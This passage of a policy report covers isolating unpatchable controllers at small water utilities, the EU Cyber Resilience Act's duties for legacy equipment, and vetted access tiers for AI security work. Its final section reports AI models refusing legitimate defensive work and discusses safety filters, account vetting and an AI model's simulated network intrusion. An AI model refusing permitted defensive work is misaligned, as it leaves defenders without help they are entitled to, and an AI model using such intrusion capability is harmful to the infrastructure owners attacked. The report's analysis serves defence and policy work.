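The Deere settlement suggests a way to allow repairs without abandoning security. Deere can require independent workshops to get the owner's consent before using its tools, as long as it doesn't make consent unreasonably hard to give. A PLC maker could similarly keep the signature check on new firmware but give each owner a key to the diagnostic functions, which it would have to do while still in business.

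## Isolating controllers that cannot be patched

When a controller's manufacturer has gone out of business, the owner will probably never get another patch. The owner can still limit who can reach the controller and prepare for an intrusion. Between May 2025 and August 2026, American and allied agencies published several sets of advice on how to do this. Most of the measures work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the firmware, so they suit old equipment better than patching does. But they need regular upkeep, and many small utilities have hardly any staff to do it.

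### Taking controllers off the internet

In *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025), CISA, the FBI, the EPA and the Department of Energy recommend removing controllers from the public internet, replacing default passwords, securing remote access, separating plant networks from office networks and practising manual operation.

The first of these makes the controller harder to reach. If Northby's exposed pump controller were as hard to reach as Southby's, an AI-assisted attack on it would take 444 days instead of 45. Northby would not have to patch anything or know which flaw the attacker had found. Disconnecting the controller would also have stopped the July attackers, who didn't need a flaw.

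Before owners can remove a controller's outside connection, they have to know it exists. In their August advice on Siemens equipment, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA list an inventory of controllers first, and they ask owners to pass the advice on to any contractor with remote access. That contractor may be the only person who knows about a modem installed at a pump station years earlier.

### Segmentation and brokered access

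Segmentation usually starts with a firewall between the office and plant networks, so that an infected laptop in billing can't send messages to a pump.

In January 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from six other countries published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which suggests dividing the plant network into segments, in some cases as small as a single device. A level sensor could then communicate only with its own controller, and an attacker who got into one pump station would have to break into the next one separately.

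Plants usually leave a gap in a controller's isolation so that contractors can connect remotely. The NCSC warns that if a contractor connects to an undivided network through a VPN (an encrypted link over the internet), that connection may reach every device in the plant. It recommends a brokered connection instead. The contractor signs in to an intermediate computer, the broker, which checks their identity and relays the session to one controller. The plant's side opens the link outward, so it doesn't have to accept incoming connections from the internet. Because the broker handles the login, this protects even an old PLC that can't check a password.

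The NCSC also advises switching such access on only when somebody needs it. If a contractor works on the system for two hours a month, the connection is open for 24 hours a year instead of 8,760.

### One-way gateways and physical switches

A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can pass data in only one direction. Typically the sending side has a light transmitter and the receiving side has only a receiver. A plant can send tank levels to the office, but no command can travel back, and a wrong setting can't change that. An attacker on the office side therefore can't exploit a flaw in the controller through the gateway.

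A diode also prevents staff from sending anything to the controller. It suits a controller that only reports a water level, but not one that an operator uses to start a pump from the office. Some sites install two diodes, one in each direction, to allow two-way traffic again. The NCSC advises against this, with some justification, because it restores much of the risk the diode was supposed to remove.

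Some controllers also have a physical switch that blocks changes to the control program. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury advise owners to leave it in the "run" position except during an update. A remote attacker can't turn the switch, so this setting should have blocked many of the program changes in the spring campaign on controllers with such a switch. Staff need to check the program before turning the switch to "run", because that also locks in any changes an attacker has already made.

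The switch has to let operators adjust settings such as the level at which a pump stops, and an attacker might adjust them too. If the firmware reads the switch's position, an attacker who uses a flaw to take control of the firmware may also be able to bypass the switch. Siemens controllers can have a similar protection in software, which costs nothing to turn on but depends on the software working properly.

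### Monitoring, clean copies and manual operation

Monitoring is easier in a plant than in an office because controllers exchange much the same messages all day. If a new control program arrives on a Sunday when no work is scheduled, something is probably wrong, whatever flaw the attacker used. The NCSC calls monitoring the last line of defence and doesn't want it to replace blocking commands that nobody needs. Somebody also has to read the alerts, and a utility with two operators may not see a Sunday alert until Monday.

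A clean backup of the control program shortens the disruption, as Braham's did in July. The agencies that investigated the spring attacks advise owners to keep backups offline, test them, and check that they don't contain an attacker's changes. Restoring a backup saved after attackers altered the program would bring their changes back, so it makes sense to keep several dated copies. The restored controller will still have the same flaw, so the utility needs to close off the attacker's route before reconnecting it.

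Being able to run equipment by hand reduces what an attacker gains by compromising its controller. CISA and its partners want utilities to test manual operation routinely. Before an emergency happens, a test can reveal that a valve has seized or that the only person who knew the procedure has retired. The NCSC adds that owners should plan how to isolate a whole site and keep it running, and should check that their contracts allow for this. For example, a contractor who has agreed only to remote support may not be free to visit the site.

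### What works against an unknown flaw

| Measure | What it makes harder or less rewarding | If the flaw is unknown and no patch will come |
|---|---|---|
| Removing internet access | Reaching the controller | Still works |
| Segmentation | Reaching the controller from another part of the network | Still works while the firewall is sound |
| Brokered access | Reaching the controller through a contractor's connection | Still works while the broker is sound |
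| One-way gateway | Sending the controller anything | Still works on that connection |
| Physical switch | Changing the control program | Works unless the flaw bypasses the switch |
| Monitoring | Staying unnoticed | Can reveal odd behaviour, but not the flaw |
| Clean copies | Causing lasting disruption | Still work, but the flaw remains |
| Manual operation | Causing a physical effect | Still works if staff notice the attack |

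Passwords aren't in the table because whether they help depends on the type of flaw. A strong password would have helped in July, but the WAGO exploit works without a password.

Firewalls and brokers run software, and AI is getting better at breaking into networks, as GPT-6 Astra did in AISI's simulation. If a similar model cut the time needed to reach Southby's controller from 400 days to 40, an attack on Southby would take 84 days instead of 444. Nobody has shown such a reduction at a real waterworks, but the possibility is a reason to combine segmentation with measures that don't depend on correct software, such as a diode, a switch in a cabinet, or an operator who can start the pump by hand.

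### A small waterworks and its contractor

Suppose Northby's waterworks has a treatment plant and four remote sites. All five locations have a cellular modem and an old PLC whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Two operators run the whole system, and a contractor connects through the modems to fix faults.

On the first day, the operators get a list of the modems from the contractor and block all connections except those from the control room and the contractor. Cutting the modems off would be safer, but then nobody could see the tank levels without driving to each tank. The operators also compare the program running on each controller with a good copy, turn each controller's switch to "run" and lock the copies in a cupboard. This takes little more than a long day of driving, if good copies exist. If only the contractor has them, the waterworks should ask for its own.

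Over the following year, Northby can move the modems to a private mobile network, separate the billing office from the plant, set up a broker and hold a manual-operation drill at each site. It may not have to design all of this itself. NCCoE's *Securing Water and Wastewater Utilities* describes an American government cybersecurity centre's project to develop a model design for water utilities and demonstrate secure remote access.

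Northby should first ask whether the contractor needs remote access at all. In this invented example, a broker costs $8,000 to install and $2,000 a year to run, and a site visit costs $300. If the contractor fixes 20 faults a year remotely, Northby saves $6,000 a year in visits, or $4,000 after running costs, and the broker pays for itself in two years. If there are only five faults a year, the visits cost $1,500, which is less than running the broker. Northby would then save money by having the contractor drive out, and would have one fewer connection to protect.

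Only replacing a controller gets rid of its old firmware. The NCSC advises owners to treat unsupported products as untrusted, regard segmentation around them as temporary, and set a date to replace them. It applies the same reasoning to supported equipment whose owner has decided not to install updates.

Official sources are much vaguer about the price. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony to Congress from its audit office, gives no figures. It cites a warning in *Securing the Future of Water* (Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force, 2025) that weaker utilities may be unable to afford upgrades.

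If the hardware, programming and testing cost $20,000 per site, another invented figure, Northby would need $100,000 for its five sites. Spread over 1,000 households and 15 years, this is less than $7 per household a year, but the town has to find the money at the start, when it also has to pay for repairs to a leaking water main. If it can replace only one controller a year, the last old one stays in service until the fifth year, so the town should begin with the site whose failure would cut off the most people.

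The new controllers should check who is sending commands, and the contract should give Northby its own copy of every program and password. The agencies behind the April advisory also tell manufacturers not to charge extra for basic security features, so Northby can cite this guidance if a salesman tries to do so.

### Added devices have flaws too

Old equipment often connects to a network through a serial-to-IP converter, a small box that passes messages between a serial cable and a modern network. It lets an owner connect a 25-year-old controller without replacing it. Forescout's *BRIDGE:BREAK* (April 2026) covers 22 new flaws in converters from Lantronix and Silex. Some of the flaws let an attacker take over a converter and alter the readings and commands that pass through it.

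The study also examined known flaws in converters from several makers and found an average of 2,304 per firmware image, including 63 critical ones, according to Forescout's *Bridge:Break* page. An automated tool counted them by matching software component versions to lists of known flaws, so the totals probably include many that an attacker couldn't use. Even if only a small fraction were usable, that would still be many flaws in a device its owner may have forgotten about.

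Forescout estimates that ten million converters are in use worldwide. The Hacker News (2026) reports that nearly 20,000 are exposed to the internet, which is about 0.2% of Forescout's estimate. To reach the rest, an attacker would first have to get into the local network, which is plausible. Attackers corrupted the firmware of converters in Ukraine's power grid in 2015, leaving operators unable to control substations remotely, and Kovacs reports that attackers recently targeted such devices in Poland too.

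Converters are meant to connect equipment, not protect it, but firewalls, brokers and modems can have the same problem. The NCSC therefore advises owners to keep devices at the edge of the plant network up to date and to replace them before their makers stop supporting them. It also advises against using an unsupported product as a security control, so an office firewall that is no longer supported is a poor choice for protecting an old PLC.

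The exchange is still usually worth making. Lantronix and Silex have released patches, and a utility can normally update a firewall without stopping a pump or retesting its control program. A micropatch could remove one flaw from the controller itself, but a firewall can block messages that would exploit flaws nobody has found yet. However, a town that feels safe after buying a firewall may not update it for ten years, and would then have two legacy devices instead of one.

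Forescout sells protection for such devices, but most of its advice is free to follow. It recommends installing the patches, using strong passwords and keeping converters off the internet.

### Staff, money and limited authority

Hinchman describes a sector of more than 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems, many of them short of staff. They must also meet legal standards for clean water, which can take priority over cybersecurity when money is tight. No law requires most small towns to protect their modems well.

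The federal government mostly offers help instead of giving orders. EPA (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency found weaknesses at 277 water systems and directly eliminated 350 vulnerabilities. That is fewer than 1% of the country's community water systems, though the agency doesn't say how many it examined. It also announced more than $9 million in grants to protect against cyberattacks and extreme weather, but only for midsize and large systems.

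CISA scans utilities' internet connections for free, which a town like Northby needs on its first day. That help may shrink, although Congress doesn't have to accept the proposed cuts. Hinchman reports that the 2027 budget request would cut funding for infrastructure assessments and related work by about 42% from 2026, and funding for CISA's work with outside organisations by about 65%.

The EPA tried to require more through a rule on state inspections, but withdrew it after a federal appeals court suspended it (EPA, 2023). When the audit office later asked the EPA to review its legal powers, the agency found that no one requires wastewater systems or certain drinking water systems to assess their cyber risks, and that it has little authority to do so itself.

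Only Congress can change that. In August 2026, Senator Adam Schiff proposed the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, which would set cybersecurity requirements for drinking water and wastewater. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Legal requirements would probably get more controllers off the internet, because disconnecting them is cheap and an inspector can check that it was done. They would do less for segmentation or monitoring unless they came with funding, since a utility with two operators doesn't have the staff to watch its network at night.

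### Project Watershed 250

The White House launched a pilot programme in Texas on 31 August 2026, five weeks after the attacks in Minnesota. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that the programme connects water utilities with companies including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, which provide free cybersecurity and AI tools for six months. CyberScoop adds that the companies will test utilities' defences by attacking them with permission. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* says the utilities will also get hands-on help with repairs.

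The help with repairs may matter most. FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) attributes small utilities' weak security to limited budgets and expertise, and a utility that lacks both gains little from a list of its vulnerabilities.

Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems and over 3,000 wastewater plants. If the teams helped ten of them every week, they would reach 260 in six months, or 2.5% of the total. That would be enough to learn what works, but most of the systems and plants would have to wait for help. WaterWorld's *Trump administration launches Texas water cybersecurity pilot* mentions plans to expand the programme nationally. The pilot runs until about the end of February 2027, and public reports so far cover only its launch.

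Six months of free help also doesn't settle who will maintain the new equipment afterward. A firewall that Microsoft's engineers install in October will need updates the following spring, when the town's two operators may be the only people left to install them.

### Whether these measures reduce attacks

Exposure is easier to measure than prevented attacks, and the measurements are encouraging. In October 2024 researchers at Censys, a company that maps internet-connected devices, found nearly 400 control screens for American water facilities online. Forty gave full control to anyone with a web browser. Censys' *Turning Off the (Information) Flow* reports that after the company told the EPA and the maker of the software, owners had secured 24% within nine days and 58% a few weeks later. By May 2025 fewer than 6% were still open to view or control without a password.

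By contrast, Dodson and colleagues saw firmware updates on only 0.5% of exposed Siemens controllers over as long as four years. The Censys owners were easier to reach than most, because they all used one maker's software and got help from a federal agency. Even so, the gap is so large that it probably means owners will close off access when somebody tells them about the problem, but often won't update firmware.

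None of these figures shows how many attacks the measures prevented. Hinchman notes that national rules for reporting cyber incidents are still under development and that the full number of incidents is unknown. Without that number, nobody can tell whether utilities that followed the advice had fewer incidents than those that didn't.

The July attacks are reasonable evidence for disconnecting controllers from the internet, because the attackers could not have reached a disconnected controller in the same way. The case for monitoring and segmentation rests more on engineering judgement. Both make sense, but a well-run utility is likely to have them along with trained staff and newer equipment, so it would be hard to tell which of these kept attackers out.

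Project Watershed 250 could produce better evidence. If more Texas utilities apply than the teams can help at once, the organisers could choose the first group by lottery and compare its incidents with those of the utilities still waiting. Serious attacks may be too rare to show a difference within six months, but the organisers could also check a year later how many controllers were back on the internet.

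## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and equipment already installed

Owners of old controllers do most of the work of protecting them and usually pay for it. The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers responsible for part of that work. From 11 December 2027, a company that sells a new controller in the EU must fix its flaws for years after the sale or risk a large fine. For equipment already installed, manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they don't have to fix them. A town with a pump controller from 2005 will therefore benefit little from the law until it buys a new one.

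### What manufacturers must do

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers hardware and software that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. That includes practically every PLC. The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules, and products made only for defence.

A manufacturer must assess a product's risks and meet the security requirements that the assessment shows are relevant. These include selling the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and in a secure configuration, controlling who gets access, and protecting its commands and programs from changes the user hasn't authorised. Applied in full, the requirements would rule out the old designs that execute any correctly formed command. However, the Act makes allowance for products that have to follow an older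 communication standard. The manufacturer can then limit the product to trusted environments or warn its users, so some new controllers may still need a firewall in front of them.

Most manufacturers can check their own compliance with the Act. Firewalls need an outside assessment, but PLCs do not, because they are not on the Act's lists of products that face stricter checks. This difference makes some sense, because one firewall can protect a whole plant, but the authorities may learn about a badly designed PLC only after it is on sale.

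After the sale, the manufacturer must provide security updates free of charge and without delay. Where technically possible, it must keep them separate from updates that add new functions, which leaves a plant less to retest. Each update must stay available for at least ten years. Once a fix is out, the manufacturer must also publish a description of the flaw, though it may wait until users have had a chance to install the fix. The Act will make it unlawful to correct flaws in covered products without telling anyone, a practice Forescout complained about in network software.

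Manufacturers must also draw up a machine-readable list of the software components in each product. It must cover at least the "top-level dependencies", the components that the product uses directly, so a TCP/IP stack bundled with an operating system could be missing. Authorities can demand to see the list, but customers have that right only if their contract grants it, so a waterworks should ask for the list before signing.

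Each member state sets its own fines. For the most serious breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit when turnover is above €600 million, so a manufacturer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €250 million.

### Three controllers

The reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. Later EU legislation doesn't appear to have moved either date. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* restated both on 27 July 2026. An amendment to the EU's AI rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 concerns how AI products comply with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement*.

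What an owner can expect depends mostly on when the manufacturer first supplied the controller in the EU.

| Manufacturer's duty under the Act | Sold in 2005, discontinued | Sold in 2024, still supported | Sold in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report flaws that attackers exploit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warn affected users about them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix flaws | No | No | Yes, normally for at least five years |
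| List the software components | No | No | Yes |
| State when support ends | No | No | Yes, at the time of purchase |

For the 2005 controller, the warning is the only new benefit, and it depends on the manufacturer still being in business. The 2024 controller is legally in the same position. Unless a contract requires support, its manufacturer could stop issuing updates without breaking the Act. However, the Act applies to each unit and not just to each model, so if the same model is still on sale in 2028, the manufacturer will have to maintain the firmware for the new units. The older units can probably use the same updates.

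A controller that the manufacturer delivered to a European distributor in November 2027 counts as an old product, even if a waterworks buys it from the distributor in 2029. The purchase date therefore doesn't show whether a product is old or new, so a buyer should look for a stated end of support, which new products must have.

Spare parts are another exception. A manufacturer may keep supplying identical parts, built to the old specifications, to replace ones that fail. Without this rule, owners might have to scrap a working production line because one module broke. But the rule also means that a new part with a 2005 design, including its flaws, could go into service in 2030.

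### How long support lasts

Manufacturers choose the support period themselves. It must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and it can be less than five years only if the product won't last that long. The European Union notes in the Act's introduction that industrial control systems often stay in use for much longer than five years. The law firm DLA Piper reports that the Commission also warned, in its draft guidance, against treating five years as the benchmark for every product. A manufacturer that supported a PLC for only five years would have to justify that choice, because it must record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request.

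A manufacturer could justify a short support period by pointing to its competitors, since the Act lets manufacturers consider what others offer for similar products. They may also consider how long their suppliers support the main components. Both considerations are reasonable, but together they could keep support short across the industry, with each company citing the others. To correct this, the Act requires authorities to publish average support periods and lets the Commission set a higher minimum for a type of product if the data suggest that manufacturers are offering too little. Any such increase will presumably come some years after 2027.

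If a waterworks buys a controller in January 2028 and keeps it for 15 years, five years of support would leave the controller without new fixes from 2033 to 2043. Ten years of support would shorten that gap to five years. During the gap, the owner carries most of the risk and must isolate the controller, replace it early or accept the exposure. The owner will know from the start the month and year when support ends, and can budget for it. A separate EU directive can make manufacturers liable for harm caused by missing security updates, but the Act doesn't settle whether that liability continues after the support period.

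The cost per controller of extending support depends on how many controllers share the firmware. If maintaining one model's firmware costs a hypothetical €300,000 a year, ten more years of support would cost €150 per unit for a model with 20,000 units in service, but €15,000 per unit for a model with 200. Owners of the rarer model might do better to buy new controllers. A long minimum support period for all PLCs would therefore add little to the unit cost of popular models but could drive specialised ones off the market.

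Longer support also does nothing for the many owners who never install updates.

### When a change turns an old product into a new one

An old product comes under the main duties if somebody makes a "substantial modification" to it after 11 December 2027. This means a change that affects whether the product meets the Act's security requirements, or that alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. A security update that reduces risk and leaves the purpose alone doesn't count. Repairs usually don't either. Applied to a 2005 pump controller, the text suggests these answers:

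| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| Replacing a failed module with an identical one | No |
| Installing a micropatch that removes one flaw | No |
| Loading a new control program for the same pump | Probably not, because running its owner's programs is what a PLC is for |
| Adding internet access to a controller that had none | Quite possibly, because it increases the risk |

The test is hard to apply to equipment this old. It depends on whether a change affects compliance with requirements that the controller never had to meet, and whether the manufacturer foresaw the change in a risk assessment that it may never have written. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) lists legacy products among the grey areas companies have run into. Roith's *CRA* (2026) concludes from two statements by VDMA, the German machinery industry's association, that manufacturers must decide open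 questions for themselves, record their reasons and check them again later.

### Whether a repairer becomes the manufacturer

A third party takes on the manufacturer's duties only if it substantially modifies a product and makes it available on the market, which means supplying it commercially. A workshop that buys old controllers, adds remote access and resells them would meet both conditions. It would then have to handle vulnerabilities and report attacks for the part it changed, or for the whole product if the change affects the whole product's security. These duties probably give small workshops a reason not to offer such upgrades.

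The Act's article on third parties covers only those who both modify a product and supply it. A waterworks that alters its own controller and keeps using it doesn't supply it, so it shouldn't become a manufacturer. DLA Piper writes that new duties can also fall on whoever commissions a modification, which may worry an owner who hires a contractor, but the article takes precedence over any guidance. It is less clear whether a contractor who substantially modifies a customer's controller and hands it back becomes a manufacturer, because a court could treat this as either a service or the supply of a product.

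Ordinary repair carries fairly little legal risk under the Act. The hackers who unlocked the Newag trains changed a stored value so that the trains would run as before, and a repair like that doesn't change the product's purpose or obviously add risk. The university that gave Northby a micropatch in the earlier example would be in a similar position if the patch does only what it should. A company that sells micropatches might still count as the manufacturer of the patches themselves, since the Act also covers software sold separately.

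The Act doesn't give repairers access to code or passwords, but two of its requirements may help them. A product must protect its programs from changes "not authorised by the user", so a manufacturer will find it hard to use this rule to justify locking out the owner. Products must normally also allow a reset to their original state. An owner who had lost the password to a 2028 controller could then reset it and reload the control program from a backup. Some PLC owners told the US Copyright Office that they lacked this option.

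### The first months of reporting

A manufacturer has to report a flaw once there is reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited it. This applies to products already on the market as well as new ones (Jones Day, 2026). *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The report goes to a national computer emergency team, which shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. Flaws that only researchers have found are exempt, so most of the 66 that Forescout discovered wouldn't have to be reported unless attackers used them.

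According to *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026), the online platform for submitting reports was not yet available on 3 September, eight days before the reporting duty began. It was running by 14 September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). The number of reports manufacturers have filed doesn't seem to be public yet. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are both due by September 2028.

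The attack on French supermarkets came one month after the reporting duty began, and two of the three Danfoss models involved were discontinued. If Danfoss had reliable evidence that the attackers used a flaw in its controllers, it had to report the flaw within 24 hours, whatever the age of the model. If the attackers got in through a customer's weak settings, it is less clear whether the duty applied. Reports are confidential, so outsiders can't normally tell whether a manufacturer has filed one.

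Keeping vulnerability reports confidential matters more for old equipment. A stolen report about a supported product loses most of its value once owners have installed the fix, but one about a discontinued controller could stay useful to attackers for as long as the controller runs. The Act requires ENISA to share information about unfixed flaws only with those who need it, and allows national teams to delay passing reports on. Tighter control of this information, however, leaves owners more dependent on the manufacturer to warn them.

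### Industry's objections

Companies have complained about overlapping paperwork. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the technology industry, wants a single entry point for incident reports under the Act and five other EU laws. It welcomed the Commission's plan for such an entry point but called for further simplification. The Act already lets a manufacturer file once for all member states, and it exempts small companies from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

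Another concern was that a routine security fix might count as a substantial modification and require a new assessment. That would have penalized manufacturers for doing what the Act is meant to encourage. The Cybersecurity Coalition (2026), an industry group, raised this concern during the April consultation and reports that the final guidance reduced the risk. It also welcomed greater flexibility over product support, but owners could be worse off if manufacturers use that flexibility to support old versions for a shorter time.

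The complaint about timing is harder to answer. The final guidance appeared less than seven weeks before reporting began and isn't legally binding, although Jones Day expects the authorities to follow it. The first European standard supporting the Act has been published, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, but any later standards will leave manufacturers less time to apply them before December 2027. The Commission replies that its guidance contains 67 practical examples aimed mainly at smaller companies. These should help manufacturers interpret the Act, but those that have to redesign a controller also need time to test it.

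### Releasing code and keys when support ends

According to the Act's introduction, which is not binding, when support ends manufacturers "should consider" giving the source code to another company that promises to keep fixing flaws, or releasing it to the public. Doing so would have partly met Woźniak's demand for source code in the Newag dispute.

The best argument for releasing the source code is that it gives owners an alternative to the original manufacturer. A contractor could fix a flaw in the code and rebuild the firmware instead of modifying the binary. Manufacturers can reasonably object that the code may include components that belong to suppliers, and that newer products may still use much of it, so publishing it could expose those products to attackers and help competitors. The Act's suggestion of a private transfer, with a contract to keep the code secret, addresses most of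 these objections. But another company will take over maintenance only if enough owners are willing to pay, which is unlikely for a controller with 200 units left.

The security argument against publishing source code has weakened because AI can now search binaries for flaws at a modest extra cost. That cost may deter a hobbyist but not a government. Owners would gain more from the code than attackers would, provided somebody uses it to write fixes, but this may not happen for abandoned equipment with few users.

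Code alone may not be enough, because a controller that accepts only signed firmware will reject a rebuilt version unless it is signed with the manufacturer's key, which the Act's suggestion doesn't cover. Publishing the key would be a mistake, because attackers could then sign altered firmware. The manufacturer could instead give the key privately to the company that takes over, or issue one last update that lets each owner install its own key. The second option is better for owners who don't want to depend on another company, though a small waterworks would have to keep its key safe for many years.

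None of this helps if the manufacturer goes bankrupt first. The Act requires a company that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers, but the company doesn't have to leave its code with anyone. A buyer can write into the purchase contract that an independent firm will hold the code, the build tools and the signing key, and release them if the manufacturer closes or ends support. The Act expressly allows buyers to ask for more than its minimum. A small town has little power to insist on such terms by itself, but it might get them as part of a group of twenty towns buying the same controller.

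## Restricting and vetting access to AI models for security work

Companies that make AI models can slow attackers down by having the models refuse some kinds of security work until the company has checked who the user is. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this. Their programmes suit security firms well, utilities fairly well and repair workshops badly. They have no effect on models that anyone can download, and by mid-2026 the best of those were only four to seven months behind the leading restricted models.

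### What Anthropic blocks and who can get more

Anyone can ask Claude to review code, fix known problems or look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Other work, such as analysing malware or checking that an exploit works, may trigger automatic filters, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. These defaults favour people who have source code, but the owner of an old PLC usually has only a binary that somebody else wrote, so it is less clear what the filters will allow them to do.

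People whose security work is blocked can apply for more access. The current version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Developing exploits, attacking systems with permission to test them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
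| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None, as the US government takes part in the review |

Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they protect their accounts. Anthropic normally logs their use of the model to check for misuse. For Red Team Access, a testing firm also needs evidence such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a CVE. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in every tier, and Anthropic can withdraw access at any time.

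Forescout joined earlier in 2026, when the programme had only one level. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* described it then as free and meant for "dual use" tasks, which can serve both attack and defence. Forescout wrote that the default limits blocked research into exploiting vulnerabilities even for defensive purposes, and that ransomware development stayed blocked after approval. It expected admission to speed up its analysis of firmware and protocols "greatly" and to help it determine sooner whether a flaw was exploitable. It made this forecast in an announcement addressed partly to customers, and has published no comparison of its work before and after. Forescout had begun finding new flaws with AI's help before joining, so the limits had not stopped all of its research.

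### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has a lower level called Blue and a higher one called Red. OpenAI recommends Blue to most security teams for work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Red gives approved organisations access to models trained for security work, although the newest, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

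Reading binaries is one of the intended uses of OpenAI's cyber defence programme. An earlier version of OpenAI's page on the programme listed reverse engineering under authorised testing, and VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* reports that GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was available only to vetted users, supported it.

The effect of approval depends on the level. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue may still help a good deal with easier work, which the test didn't cover, but a researcher who needs an exploit would gain almost nothing from it.

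### The same request from a defender, a repairer and an attacker

Suppose three people each give an AI agent the firmware of Northby's pump controller and ask which part of it checks the password. The first is a security researcher looking for flaws, the second is a repairer whose customer has lost the password, and the third wants to stop the pump. The correct answer is the same for all three. Whether it does any harm depends on who owns the controller and what the person does next, which is information the model doesn't have.

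Filtering by request alone blocks many honest users because most people who ask are honest. If 1,000 people a month ask such questions and ten of them are attackers, a filter that stops 90% of the attackers and 10% of everyone else will block nine attackers and 99 honest users. These figures are invented, but even a considerably better filter would block more honest users than attackers.

This is why the companies have started checking people as well as requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI as focusing less on what its models can do and more on who gets access to the most sensitive abilities. An identity check can confirm that an applicant works for a real company, but it can't predict what an employee will do next year or stop a thief from using a stolen account. The rules on logins should make theft harder, but OpenAI's *Request Daybreak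 Access* says the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

The companies can also restrict only the later stages of the work. Researchers, repairers and attackers all need to understand the firmware, but only attackers need an exploit that works reliably on somebody else's controller. Anthropic's tiers partly follow this division, since developing exploits requires a higher tier than confirming a vulnerability. In practice, legitimate work can also involve the restricted steps. A researcher may have to write an exploit to convince a manufacturer that a flaw is real, and a repairer who gets past a manufacturer's lock is bypassing a security check.

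### Complaints from defenders

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and that researchers met persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model reserved for vetted users. That model completed 57.3% of the advanced requests. In response, OpenAI trained a successor that refuses less. Anthropic likewise warns approved users that its filters may still interrupt permitted work while it refines them.

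Nobody has published figures on how much defensive work the limits have delayed. In one case that AppSec Santa (2026) describes, Anthropic's safeguards blocked a researcher, and the company approved the same researcher within three hours. The newsletter called the block "the right call" and guessed that applications are accepted on the strength of public work, such as published research or named CVEs. Three hours is a short delay, but someone with a public record of finding flaws is also the easiest kind of applicant to check.

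### Whether small utilities and repair shops can qualify

Northby's waterworks could probably get Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier. Anthropic names operators of critical infrastructure among the intended users and considers this tier suitable for most of them. The waterworks would need a paid plan and proof that it exists. From 15 December 2026, it would also need a login method that resists phishing, such as a hardware key. A town with two operators should be able to meet these requirements.

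Using the access would be harder. Neither operator can read firmware, and in the Danfoss experiment the agent needed somebody who could recognise a wrong answer. Northby's contractor might have such a person, but Anthropic's approval normally covers only an organisation's own systems. A contractor using the model for customers needs a separate approval for each service and must review the results before the customer sees them. OpenAI doesn't let approved users extend Daybreak to their customers, but it allows tests on another organisation's system with explicit permission. A contractor would be wise to ask which rule applies before starting.

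OpenAI has gone further in offering utilities help. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, most of it intended for use within six months. Water and electricity operators are among those given priority. After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits and technical assistance. OpenAI reports that teams used this help to review code and settings and to prepare fixes without interrupting the water supply. It doesn't say how many utilities took part or whether any of the fixes concerned controllers. The training is probably worth more to a small town than the credits, which may go unused without it.

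Repair workshops are in a worse position, since neither company mentions repair as an intended use. Anthropic built its programme for defence and warns that organisations whose main business is something else may not be eligible. That could exclude SPS, the workshop in the Newag dispute, which services trains. SPS would also need the extra approval for outside work, because it would be working on a customer's equipment. The hackers it hired would have had a better chance, because they could cite earlier research.

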